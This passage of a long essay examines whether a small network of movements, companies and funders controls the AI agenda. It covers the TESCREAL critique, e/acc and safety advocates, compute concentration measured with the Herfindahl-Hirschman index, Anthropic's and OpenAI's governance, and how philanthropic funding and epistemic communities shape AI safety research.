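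A bigger problem is deciding who counts as a believer. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone linked to more than one part of it. Yudkowsky fits both definitions, but an effective altruist who reads LessWrong and doesn't want to live forever fits only the second. Gebru stretched the label further in May 2023. When Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom, she tweeted that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, according to People of Color in Tech (2023). If citing Bostrom is enough, almost everyone who writes about AI risk counts as a believer.

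### An inch apart on the map

Torres compared the two camps at length in the Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written just after Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023. On an imaginary five-by-five-foot map of ideologies, Torres places e/acc and effective altruism about an inch apart, and AI ethics about three feet from both.

Torres admits that the two camps, though close, have real disagreements. Verdon gives an AI catastrophe a "zero or near zero probability", while many longtermists think it quite likely. Longtermists want governments to regulate AGI, while most accelerationists trust the market. The camps also want to maximise different things. Verdon starts from a speculative physics theory that life arose because it is good at using up energy. He concludes that civilisation should use as much energy as it can, first a planet's, then a star's,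 then a galaxy's. Longtermists want as much value as possible, which for many of them means as many happy lives as possible.

The two camps describe similar futures. William MacAskill, who co-founded effective altruism, makes a moral case for settling space, and Verdon wants to settle it too. Both fear technological stagnation. Verdon writes of spreading "the light of consciousness to the stars", and Musk, who has called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", speaks of a duty to keep that light going. Neither movement insists that future people must have biological bodies.

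Some insiders agree that the two camps hold similar beliefs. Verdon has said that effective altruism and e/acc "align on quite a few things". When someone asked on Twitter whether there was an e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI warfare and mass surveillance, Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, replied that the word for that was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days after the board dismissed Altman, calls himself a doomer who is "basically e/acc" about everything except human-level AI.

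These remarks are good evidence that leading safety advocates like technology and share much of their opponents' enthusiasm for futuristic ideas. But every remark makes an exception for AI, so together they are poor evidence that the two camps agree about it. It would be odd to call the camps' views nearly identical when one camp thinks the technology they disagree about could be deadly.

Torres is right that the two camps are an inch apart on the map if it measures their views about the year one million. But few groups disagree more about what a government should do about AI next year, and the shared-assumptions premise is about that question. Torres's examples on the safety side also come largely from the philosophers who founded longtermism, whereas Hinton and Bengio came to the subject by building neural networks.

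### Three beliefs checked against the texts

Critics usually say that both camps today believe that AGI is near, that it will transform everything, and that technical people must steer it.

Safety advocates have long said that AGI was near. Torres recalls in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* that in the early 2000s Yudkowsky expected his own team to build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010". Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares is more careful. Its central claim, quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. That claim gives no date, although a call for a worldwide shutdown would make little sense if the danger were a century off.

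Accelerationists don't have to believe that AGI is near, because someone who expects AI to be only useful software can still object to regulating it. Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

The belief the camps most clearly share is that AI will transform everything. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's essay in the magazine Asterisk, is hostile to the TESCREAL label but concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree on a good deal. Brennan writes that both think human minds aren't special, the future will get very strange very quickly, AI is among the technologies that matter most, and intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. But they still disagree about a lot. Yudkowsky's whole argument concerns machines that pursue their own goals, and Andreessen, who compares AI to a toaster, thinks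 there will be no such machines.

The two camps also disagree about what duty follows from AI's importance. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) compares OpenAI's plan to make AGI "an amplifier of humanity" while navigating "massive risks" with Andreessen's warning that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and treats both as claims of an ethical obligation to build. That is a fair account of OpenAI and Andreessen, but Yudkowsky thinks the obligation is to stop building.

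Luke Muehlhauser, a former colleague of Yudkowsky's, once wrote that "mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers" must save the world. Few people would say that in public now. Neither Yudkowsky nor Verdon proposes that a committee of engineers steer AI. After an attack on Altman in 2026, Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Verdon wants competition to spread power among "the meek".

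Critics often add that both camps think AGI is inevitable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds this belief in two essays by company heads, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman presents AGI as the next in a series of historical ages, as if nobody had decided to build it. The case against Amodei is weaker. He writes that AI makes "the logic starker and the destination clearer", but that destination is democracy and the rule of law, which he says humanity was heading toward "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

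The description fits the people who run frontier companies better than it fits either camp. They tend to believe that AGI is close, that it will change everything, and that they are the ones to handle it. Yudkowsky accepts the first two beliefs, and Andreessen perhaps only one.

### Which options the shared beliefs leave out

Brennan compares the two camps to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree on nearly everything, since both want elections and free speech. Few people object to that agreement, because few who live under it want a king. To show that the AI camps' common ground is harmful, critics have to name something that many people want and both camps rule out.

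The option they usually name is not to build AGI at all. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* warns that talk of AGI gives the technology "a veneer of inevitability", since if one company doesn't build it another supposedly will, and that this gives governments an excuse to do nothing. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that treating superintelligence as destiny makes it look more urgent than democratic governance.

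This criticism is right about the companies and e/acc but badly wrong about safety advocates, who are the best-known supporters of not building AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global shutdown. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues for closing "the gates" to both AGI and superintelligence, and for building tools that people can control. Gebru and Torres end their own paper with a similar request for "well-defined, well-scoped systems". Torres counts the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre runs, among the leading TESCREAL organisations.

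His colleague Max Tegmark was just as direct in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, where he explained that the institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence left its terms loose on purpose, because the exact wording of a law can wait until there is political will for a ban.

Believing in powerful AGI doesn't commit anyone to racing for it. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a racer must assume that AGI is reasonably close, that whoever controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate every rival), and that someone else is also racing, since otherwise there is no hurry. The claim that a country *morally* ought to race also assumes that the world will be much better off if that country wins. A reader can accept that AGI is close and powerful and still reject the race, as the paper does.

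Torres replies that a ban may only postpone the same utopia. Asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky said that enough must survive to keep "a chance of reaching the stars someday". The reply is chilling, and it supports what Torres says about Yudkowsky's motives. Those motives matter less to the range of options, because legislators can pass a ban without sharing its supporters' dreams. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so Torres and Yudkowsky would probably vote the same way on the largest single decision about AI.

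The charge is much stronger on present harms. When an interviewer asked Tegmark in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that machines replacing us was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which includes both remarks, analyzed 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers.

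Silva's definitions account for some of that gap. Silva put each paper in only one category, using "ethics" for research on the harms AI causes to people and groups, and "safety" for work on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe in highly capable systems. A safety researcher who wrote a paper about racist hiring software would therefore usually have counted as an ethics researcher. The companies' own safety rules, which Silva also discusses, are clearer evidence. Most of them set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control, but none for discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's rules are exceptions.

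*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records an unkind explanation from AI ethics researchers, that extinction worries elites because it is almost the only harm from AI that would reach them. A simpler explanation is that anyone who believes there is a five percent chance that everybody dies will put that first, whatever their income. Accelerationists neglect AI's other harms for a different reason, since someone who measures delay in lives lost will resent an audit for bias as much as an audit for extinction risk.

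Gebru and Torres also describe how belief in general-purpose AI can harm other people. An executive at Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, reported that investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete. At the time, the big companies' models performed poorly in those languages. The investors had assumed that a general-purpose model would soon do Lesan's job, and nobody had argued against the start-up's approach.

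### Brennan's reply and the use of ancestry

Brennan mainly objects that Torres attributes the premises behind a conversation to everyone taking part in it. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven movements. Calling them all TESCREALists treats people who disagree as one bloc.

Brennan also thinks the label explains little, because the dispute is over facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within thirty years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. Concern for future people doesn't divide the two either, since anyone who wants higher petrol prices now to save an island a century from now already cares about future people.

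Brennan's argument is mostly convincing, but it goes too far in attributing the whole dispute to Torres's rejection of technological progress. Torres has called for an end to economic growth, which few readers will accept. But a reader can support vaccines and growth and still think that a few people with similar tastes in fiction have too much say over AI. Brennan partly concedes this, and would like to hear more from people who "didn't obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16".

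James Hughes and Eli Sennesh are harsher in their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, which they discussed on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They accuse the critics of conspiracy thinking and of ignoring the left-wing side of each philosophy. They are right about the left-wing side, but the charge of conspiracy thinking is unfair because Gebru and Torres describe shared ideas and overlapping membership, which need no secret plan.

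The eugenics argument has a different weakness. It is an example of what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a belief because of where it came from. Galton also invented the correlation coefficient, and Ronald Fisher, another eugenicist, developed much of modern statistics. Researchers now use those methods to show that an algorithm discriminates against Black patients, and the methods' origins don't make that finding less valid. The same kind of argument can be made against the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that one commenter suspected was satire, traces them to a four-century campaign in the arts on behalf of charismatic authority.

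The TESCREAL history can't refute a belief about AI, but it can still help a policymaker judge how many people reached that belief independently. Accelerationists and safety advocates can't stand each other, yet both expect AI to remake the world. Their agreement is weaker evidence if both learned to expect this from the same mailing lists in the 1990s. Hinton's view is stronger evidence because he spent decades outside those circles and changed his mind late.

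### If the shared belief was right

Gebru and Torres began circulating their argument in 2023, when it was still reasonable to think that AGI was largely a sales pitch. AI systems now do work in programming and research mathematics that few sceptics expected to see for decades. When two groups make the same prediction and it comes true, there is less reason to attribute their agreement to a common source. Emily Bender complained that both camps take AI to be real, imminent and inevitable. "Real" now looks plainly correct and "imminent" at least reasonable.

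If Torres is right that believers in AGI founded the leading companies, the prediction came true partly because the people who made it set out to make it come true. Its success therefore doesn't show that the outcome was inevitable, just as predicting a bridge and then building it doesn't show that the bridge would have been built anyway.

Gebru and Torres's engineering argument is that nobody can properly test a system meant for every task, because it has no defined job to test it against. Their example was Galactica, a science assistant that Meta withdrew in 2022 after three days because it confidently produced nonsense. Today's models are much better, but that hasn't resolved the problem, because people also use them for far more things and there is more to test.

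Faster AI progress is a reason to take both catastrophe and present harms more seriously, since it also puts AI into more decisions about jobs, loans and medical care.

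## Who controls the models, the computing power and the companies

If a small group controls the AI agenda, as critics claim, it is probably the companies that build AI, because they have the chips, the money and the models. Critics often cite these resources as proof of the companies' influence, which is harder to measure.

### Two ways to measure concentration

Economists often measure concentration by adding up the shares of the few largest firms. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the top two have 70 percent. That figure is easy to understand, but it would be the same if the top two had 35 percent each, or if one had 50 and the other 20.

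The Herfindahl-Hirschman index reflects the difference. It is the sum of the firms' squared percentage shares, and squaring gives large firms extra weight. In the example, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Four equal firms would score 2,500, a monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of hundreds of small firms scores close to zero.

American officials use the index to judge mergers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* classifies a market above 1,800 as "highly concentrated" and a rise of more than 100 points as significant. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 400. The 1,800 threshold is partly a matter of judgment. The department used 2,500 until 2023, so a market with a score of 2,000 became "highly concentrated" that year even if no firm's market share had changed.

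### From finished models back to chips

The AI industry looks more concentrated the further back one goes from the finished product. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, puts industry's share of notable AI models at over 90 percent. This figure is better evidence of universities' decline in AI development than of any one company's dominance, because the models could come from three companies or thirty. Quartz's summary of the survey lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025.

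The figures for computing power are better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's growth, estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its estimates are consistent with shares of roughly 25 percent for Google, 17 for Microsoft, 13 for Amazon, 11 for Meta and 5 for Oracle, and the squares of those shares add up to about 1,230. Smaller cloud companies, Chinese firms and others owned the remaining 29 percent, and even an owner with 10 percent would add only 100 to that sum.

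So ownership of AI chips is probably not highly concentrated by the standard for mergers, even though 71 percent sounds high. The calculation is rough because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of the chips to unnamed "other" customers, and because a stock of chips isn't a market in the sense the merger rules intend. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated.

The companies that train AI models often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta probably used less than half. OpenAI rents most of its chips from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google.

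At the start of the supply chain, a single foundry in Taiwan makes the chips that provide almost all the computing power behind leading models. If its share is 95 percent or more, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration for that stage is above 9,000, out of a maximum of 10,000.

The cost of competing keeps most others out. Companies and investors now put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into AI computing. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic alone had committed to $417 billion in future leases on computing power and infrastructure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, estimated the company's total computing commitments at about $800 billion. That is more than 25,000 times the grant that got Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board, so even a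 foundation that can still shape safety research can no longer buy a seat on a frontier company's board.

Suppliers can put pressure on Anthropic without holding voting shares. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it also sold about $26 billion of non-voting stock to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese foundry (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), which examined the contracts, found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Google also rents chips to Anthropic and sells a rival model.

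### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic is a good case to examine in detail because it had to publish its rules to sell shares. The company has five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
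| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1 percent on most matters, including the directors the trust doesn't pick | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

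Public investors who want bigger profits and fewer delays for safety can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the co-founders, even if they all vote the same way. The co-founders' single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes. Each co-founder has pledged to donate 80 percent of their stake, but the donations wouldn't reduce that percentage. The public's votes matter only if most of the co-founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, in which case its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

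In a dispute with the co-founders, the trust could use its power to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, a majority that can dismiss the chief executive. The co-founders alone have no say over those four seats, but on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. At OpenAI in 2023, staff helped to defeat the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and they also have a formal vote, though only on some questions.

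Safety advocates worry most about a model that some people inside the company think is too dangerous to release. In that case, the trust has less power than its control of the board suggests. Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit rule that decisions about releasing such a model must go to the board.

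The trustees have a right to advance notice of certain major actions. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on LessWrong, these include handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees would then have to act through the directors they had chosen. They could choose a majority of the board, but in October 2026, shortly before the offering, one of their four seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

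The trustees elect their own successors, and the co-founders helped choose the first trustees. The current four are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity, Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Only Shah has an obvious link to effective altruism. He used to be a managing director of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. Mowshowitz, who thinks AI could kill everyone, complains that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. His complaint is some evidence that the safety movement doesn't control the trust, whatever its influence on the rest of Anthropic.

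The co-founders' special share disappears if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust's relative power will probably grow as the co-founders leave.

### OpenAI, Meta and xAI

OpenAI gives its non-profit foundation more formal power than Anthropic gives its trust. The foundation owns 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, its safety committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

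But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in both roles "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has made some exceptions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and observes the commercial board without a vote. Ordinarily, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee has to step in to stop the release.

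Meta and xAI have simpler control structures. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15 percent of its shares, according to Weinberg, a reporter at The Information. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI. SpaceX gave Musk shares with extra votes before it went public in June 2026. Neither Meta nor xAI has a body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation that can appoint directors against the founder's wishes.

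This is strong evidence that very few people control the frontier companies, a fact that makes even Amodei uneasy, but weaker evidence that those people form the single network critics describe. Zuckerberg has never belonged to the safety camp, Musk quarrels with most of the others, and the two companies with the closest ties to safety advocates are the ones with arrangements that let outsiders object.

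### What the power covers and what limits it

The people in charge of these companies decide which models to train, when and to whom to release them, and what to publish about them. Their power over what is published gives the strongest support to the control premise. According to Stanford HAI, the most capable models are the least transparent, because developers increasingly withhold their training code, the size of their datasets and the number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns). An index of how much developers disclose rose from 37 to 58 between 2023 and 2024, but Stanford HAI found that companies then became less open.

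Secrecy of this kind can keep a question off the agenda without anyone arguing against it, which is the sort of power Bachrach and Baratz described. A researcher can't find out whose writing a model learned from, or how many workers labelled its data, if the company won't tell. Academics still test how finished models behave, but companies' choices about disclosure affect which studies are possible, and few outside researchers could afford to train a comparable model and look inside that instead.

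Control over release is less complete. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and change it, and its developer can't take it back. The best of these models are Chinese and trail the leading American ones by some months. In the Stanford survey's comparison, Anthropic's top model led the best Chinese competitor by only 2.7 percentage points in March 2026. An American company that refuses to release a dangerous ability may therefore only delay its spread, and it can't stop users it refuses to serve from going elsewhere.

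This limits American companies more than it spreads power to the public, because the good Chinese models also come from a few companies, which answer to a government that nobody can vote out. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, although Chinese state funds have invested an estimated $184 billion in the country's AI firms since 2000.

Each year it becomes much cheaper to reach a given level of performance, so small firms can soon afford levels that only the leaders could reach before. They still can't afford to match the leading models, because the computing power behind those models has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022.

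Customers leave a company that falls behind. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz considers this growth disappointing, and blames it partly on models that users disliked and on OpenAI's impressive new model. But customers who leave one frontier company mostly go to another. They push all of the companies towards better products, and perhaps faster releases, without giving anyone outside the industry a say in what it builds.

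Courts and elected officials can give outsiders a say, but only in limited ways. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated mission of developing AI responsibly. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so a translator who loses work to Anthropic's model, Claude, cannot do so. The shareholders who sue must own at least 2 percent of the stock or, in a listed company, stock worth at least $2 million.

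California's attorney general had leverage over OpenAI because the company began as a charity and needed the state not to object when it restructured in 2025. The agreement that followed includes the foundation's power to appoint directors and its committee's power to halt releases. Californians elect their attorney general, so voters had a representative in one of the most important decisions about how a frontier company is run. Anthropic, which was never a charity, has not had to bargain with the state in this way.

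### Why owning the chips is not setting the agenda

The concentration of AI production shows who can build AI, but it doesn't prove that the same people decide what society discusses. Dahl found the same mistake in Mills, whom he criticized for treating a group's means to rule as proof that it actually rules.

A company can control AI production without controlling the agenda, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC is the clearest example. It makes almost all the chips behind leading models and could bring the industry to a halt, yet its executives barely figure in arguments about extinction, bias or regulation. Yudkowsky has shaped those arguments for two decades without owning a data centre. Gebru and Bender have also changed how reporters and officials talk about AI, while attacking the companies that own the chips.

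A critic can answer that a frontier company sets the agenda by releasing a product. Hardly any legislators were asking about chatbots in October 2022, but many were a few months later, because OpenAI had put ChatGPT online. OpenAI didn't need sympathetic columnists to get that attention, and no rival movement could have got it with an open letter. The handful of people who can approve a release therefore have real power over when the public pays attention to AI. The release gave OpenAI much less power over what people said next. They argued about cheating in exams, artists' rights, lost jobs and human extinction, most of which a company with a new product to sell would have preferred to avoid.

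## How a few funders, forums and authors shape AI safety research

A new product can get people talking about AI, but much of what they say about AI's dangers comes from researchers. Journalists and officials now speak of "alignment" and "scheming" because AI safety researchers did so first. If a few people decide what those researchers study, they have some control over the agenda, which would support the control premise, though only for one small field.

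### How a topic becomes popular

Safety researchers choose their own topics. A young researcher looks for one that a funder will pay for and a mentor can teach, and preferably one whose results an employer might want.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its answers, is a good example. Transformer reported that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety considers the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and blames it on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Beginners left the training programmes wanting to do this work and needing supervisors, so some academics who study language models took it up too. Two of them, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, joked about the incentives in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

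Hendrycks may be overstating grantmakers' influence on interpretability research. If a model might deceive the people who question it, examining its internals is an obvious approach, and many researchers would find that work interesting without a grant. Google DeepMind also announced in late 2025 that it was scaling back some of its interpretability work, so a large employer was able to move away from a fashionable topic when it wanted to.

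Employers also influence research by deciding what their staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, who mostly worried about how a paper would look. Researchers learned to avoid projects they didn't expect to pass review, so the process also affected which studies were started. A former OpenAI researcher, who may be the same person, said the company held claims about how good AI would be to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. This evidence comes from one or two anonymous people's memories of one company.

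Hiring also shapes AI safety research. In their *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) observed that the big companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems.

How funders define AI safety affects who gets money. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition under which a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. An audit of biased hiring software would qualify. They argue that this definition conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. A funder with a narrower definition can reject the audit as off-topic without assessing its quality.

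### One foundation and a thousand researchers

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds.

The grants average about $107 million a year over those 23 months or so. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, which compiles other people's estimates, puts all philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024 at between $110 million and $130 million. Dividing the first figure by the second gives Coefficient a share of at least 80 percent. That is probably too high, because the two counts may not cover the same kinds of work and the foundation may have given more in 2025 than in 2024. But even if it gave only a third of its grant money in 2024, that would be $68 million, more than half of the $130 million estimate.

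According to the same compilation, the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, roughly 600 of them in technical research. One foundation probably supplies most of the charitable money for this small field.

A dominant funder is a problem even if its judgment is excellent. Suppose that a good but unusual proposal has a 30 percent chance of convincing any given funder. If it can go to five funders who judge independently, its chance of convincing at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. The advantage shrinks if the five take advice from the same people, and it disappears if they always agree. The friendships and marriages across safety organisations make it less likely that a second funder will judge a proposal independently of the first.

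Coefficient dominates only charitable funding, though, and frontier companies now do much of the research themselves and can afford to. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $180 million a day, more than the compilation's estimate of all philanthropic giving to AI safety in 2024. Critics concerned about who controls safety research today probably have more reason to worry about the companies than about the foundation.

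If even a small part of the fortune that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away goes to AI safety, Coefficient's share of the funding will fall and researchers will have more funders to apply to. But many researchers would then depend on donors whose wealth rises and falls with Anthropic's stock price, while part of their job is to find out whether Anthropic's models are dangerous.

### Four places where a community keeps itself going

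Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a group of experts who share values, beliefs about causes and standards of evidence, and who push for policies together. Peter Haas, who did most to popularise the term in 1992, applied it to the atmospheric scientists who pressed governments to ban the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Those scientists had a good deal of influence, and they were right. Showing that AI safety is an epistemic community therefore doesn't show that anything is wrong with it.

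UCLA researcher Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton applied the idea to AI safety in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). It appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper on the TESCREAL movements. Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community. In announcing a talk on the research, Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) listed the four "core sites" the team had examined: online community-building, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

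Community-building happens on web forums and through career advice. Interviewed in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that recruits tended to have studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, though some were philosophers. They read the same few books, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Some insiders share her unease about recruitment. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from about 2023, warns that many of the people who run university clubs and retreats aren't experts in AI, and have a reason to recruit students without checking whether the arguments are sound. Another post, *AI safety undervalues founders*, complains that the careers charity 80,000 Hours favours researchers over people who start organisations. That preference may explain why so many newcomers want to write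 papers.

Forecasts influence research because funders use them to judge what is urgent. Someone who expects AGI in three years has little reason to pay for a six-year doctorate. Ahmed also told Overthink that the community had created its own polling organisations, which survey people on whether AI will kill everyone and send the results to journalists and policymakers. She conceded that other movements had always done the same.

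Ahmed's complaint is most serious at the third site, research papers. She said that people post work on forums without peer review, and that others build on it very quickly because everyone feels that time is short.

Prize competitions look like the most open of the four, since anyone can enter. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Future Fund, offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its estimates of the risk from AI. The fund collapsed along with Bankman-Fried's business before the deadline. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 and gave one of its two $50,000 first prizes to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to an essay attacking a well-known argument that AI would suddenly escape its makers' control. A community that wanted only agreement wouldn't have paid for those essays.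 But the funder had picked the question, so an entrant could win by arguing that catastrophe was unlikely, but not by arguing that the money should go to research on biased courts.

Ahmed and colleagues began with the list of grants the Future Fund had made by 2022 and looked at who received them. This was a sensible way to study a field with no membership list, but it selects people who wanted an effective altruist's money. It can't show what other safety researchers were doing, and without a comparison to another young field it can't show that this one is unusually closed. Some recipients may hardly have belonged to the community. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors had used the fund's money to take a term off from teaching and thought of it as just another grant.

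She had a stronger complaint about disclosure. She and her colleagues had found people on the forums advising each other not to mention that a project was connected to effective altruism. Medical researchers have to declare who pays them, and it is hard to see why safety researchers shouldn't.

The special issue's editors told Hendrix that several of its papers had struggled to find a publisher, partly because earlier reviewers found them too negative or too sweeping, and that the contributors had then reviewed each other's work. The best-known study of the small, like-minded AI safety circle was therefore itself reviewed by a small group of people who broadly agreed. That doesn't make its findings false, but critics who accept this arrangement for *First Monday* can't dismiss a LessWrong post merely because the author's friends were the first to comment on it.

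Later writers have also cited the study for more than it can support. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites it in describing a culture that "drives much of today's research and policymaking", but a study of how a community recruits and publishes can't establish that the community influences anyone outside it. The same theory can even support the opposite attitude. ANU RegNet's talk *AI governance and epistemic community theory* applies it to the question of when policymakers ought to defer to researchers who fear superintelligence.

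### The distance between safety and ethics

The largest count of who works with whom covers AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They scored each paper from 0 to 1 by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. A score of 1 counted as pure safety, 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

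These numbers are evidence against the broadest version of the control premise. Pure safety papers made up only 2.8 percent of all papers at the conferences, and pure ethics papers made up 2.9 percent. The count leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much safety work appears, but including them would not plausibly make safety the main subject of AI research.

The study's main result is a homophily of 83.1 percent, meaning that about five in six co-authorship ties link authors in the same group. This figure means little without a comparison to chance. Among authors with at least two papers, 27 percent were pure safety, 22 percent were pure ethics and 51 percent were mixed. If these three groups had mingled at random, about 38 percent of ties would have been within a group (0.27² + 0.22² + 0.51²).

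But Roytburg and Miller's other figures show that they can't have used three groups. They report that 73.5 percent of ties involving a safety researcher, and 68.2 percent of ties involving an ethics researcher, stayed on the same side. So for every tie between the two sides, there were 2.77 within safety (0.735 ÷ 0.265) and 2.14 within ethics (0.682 ÷ 0.318). That puts 4.92 of every 5.92 ties within one side, which is exactly 83.1 percent and leaves no room for a third group.

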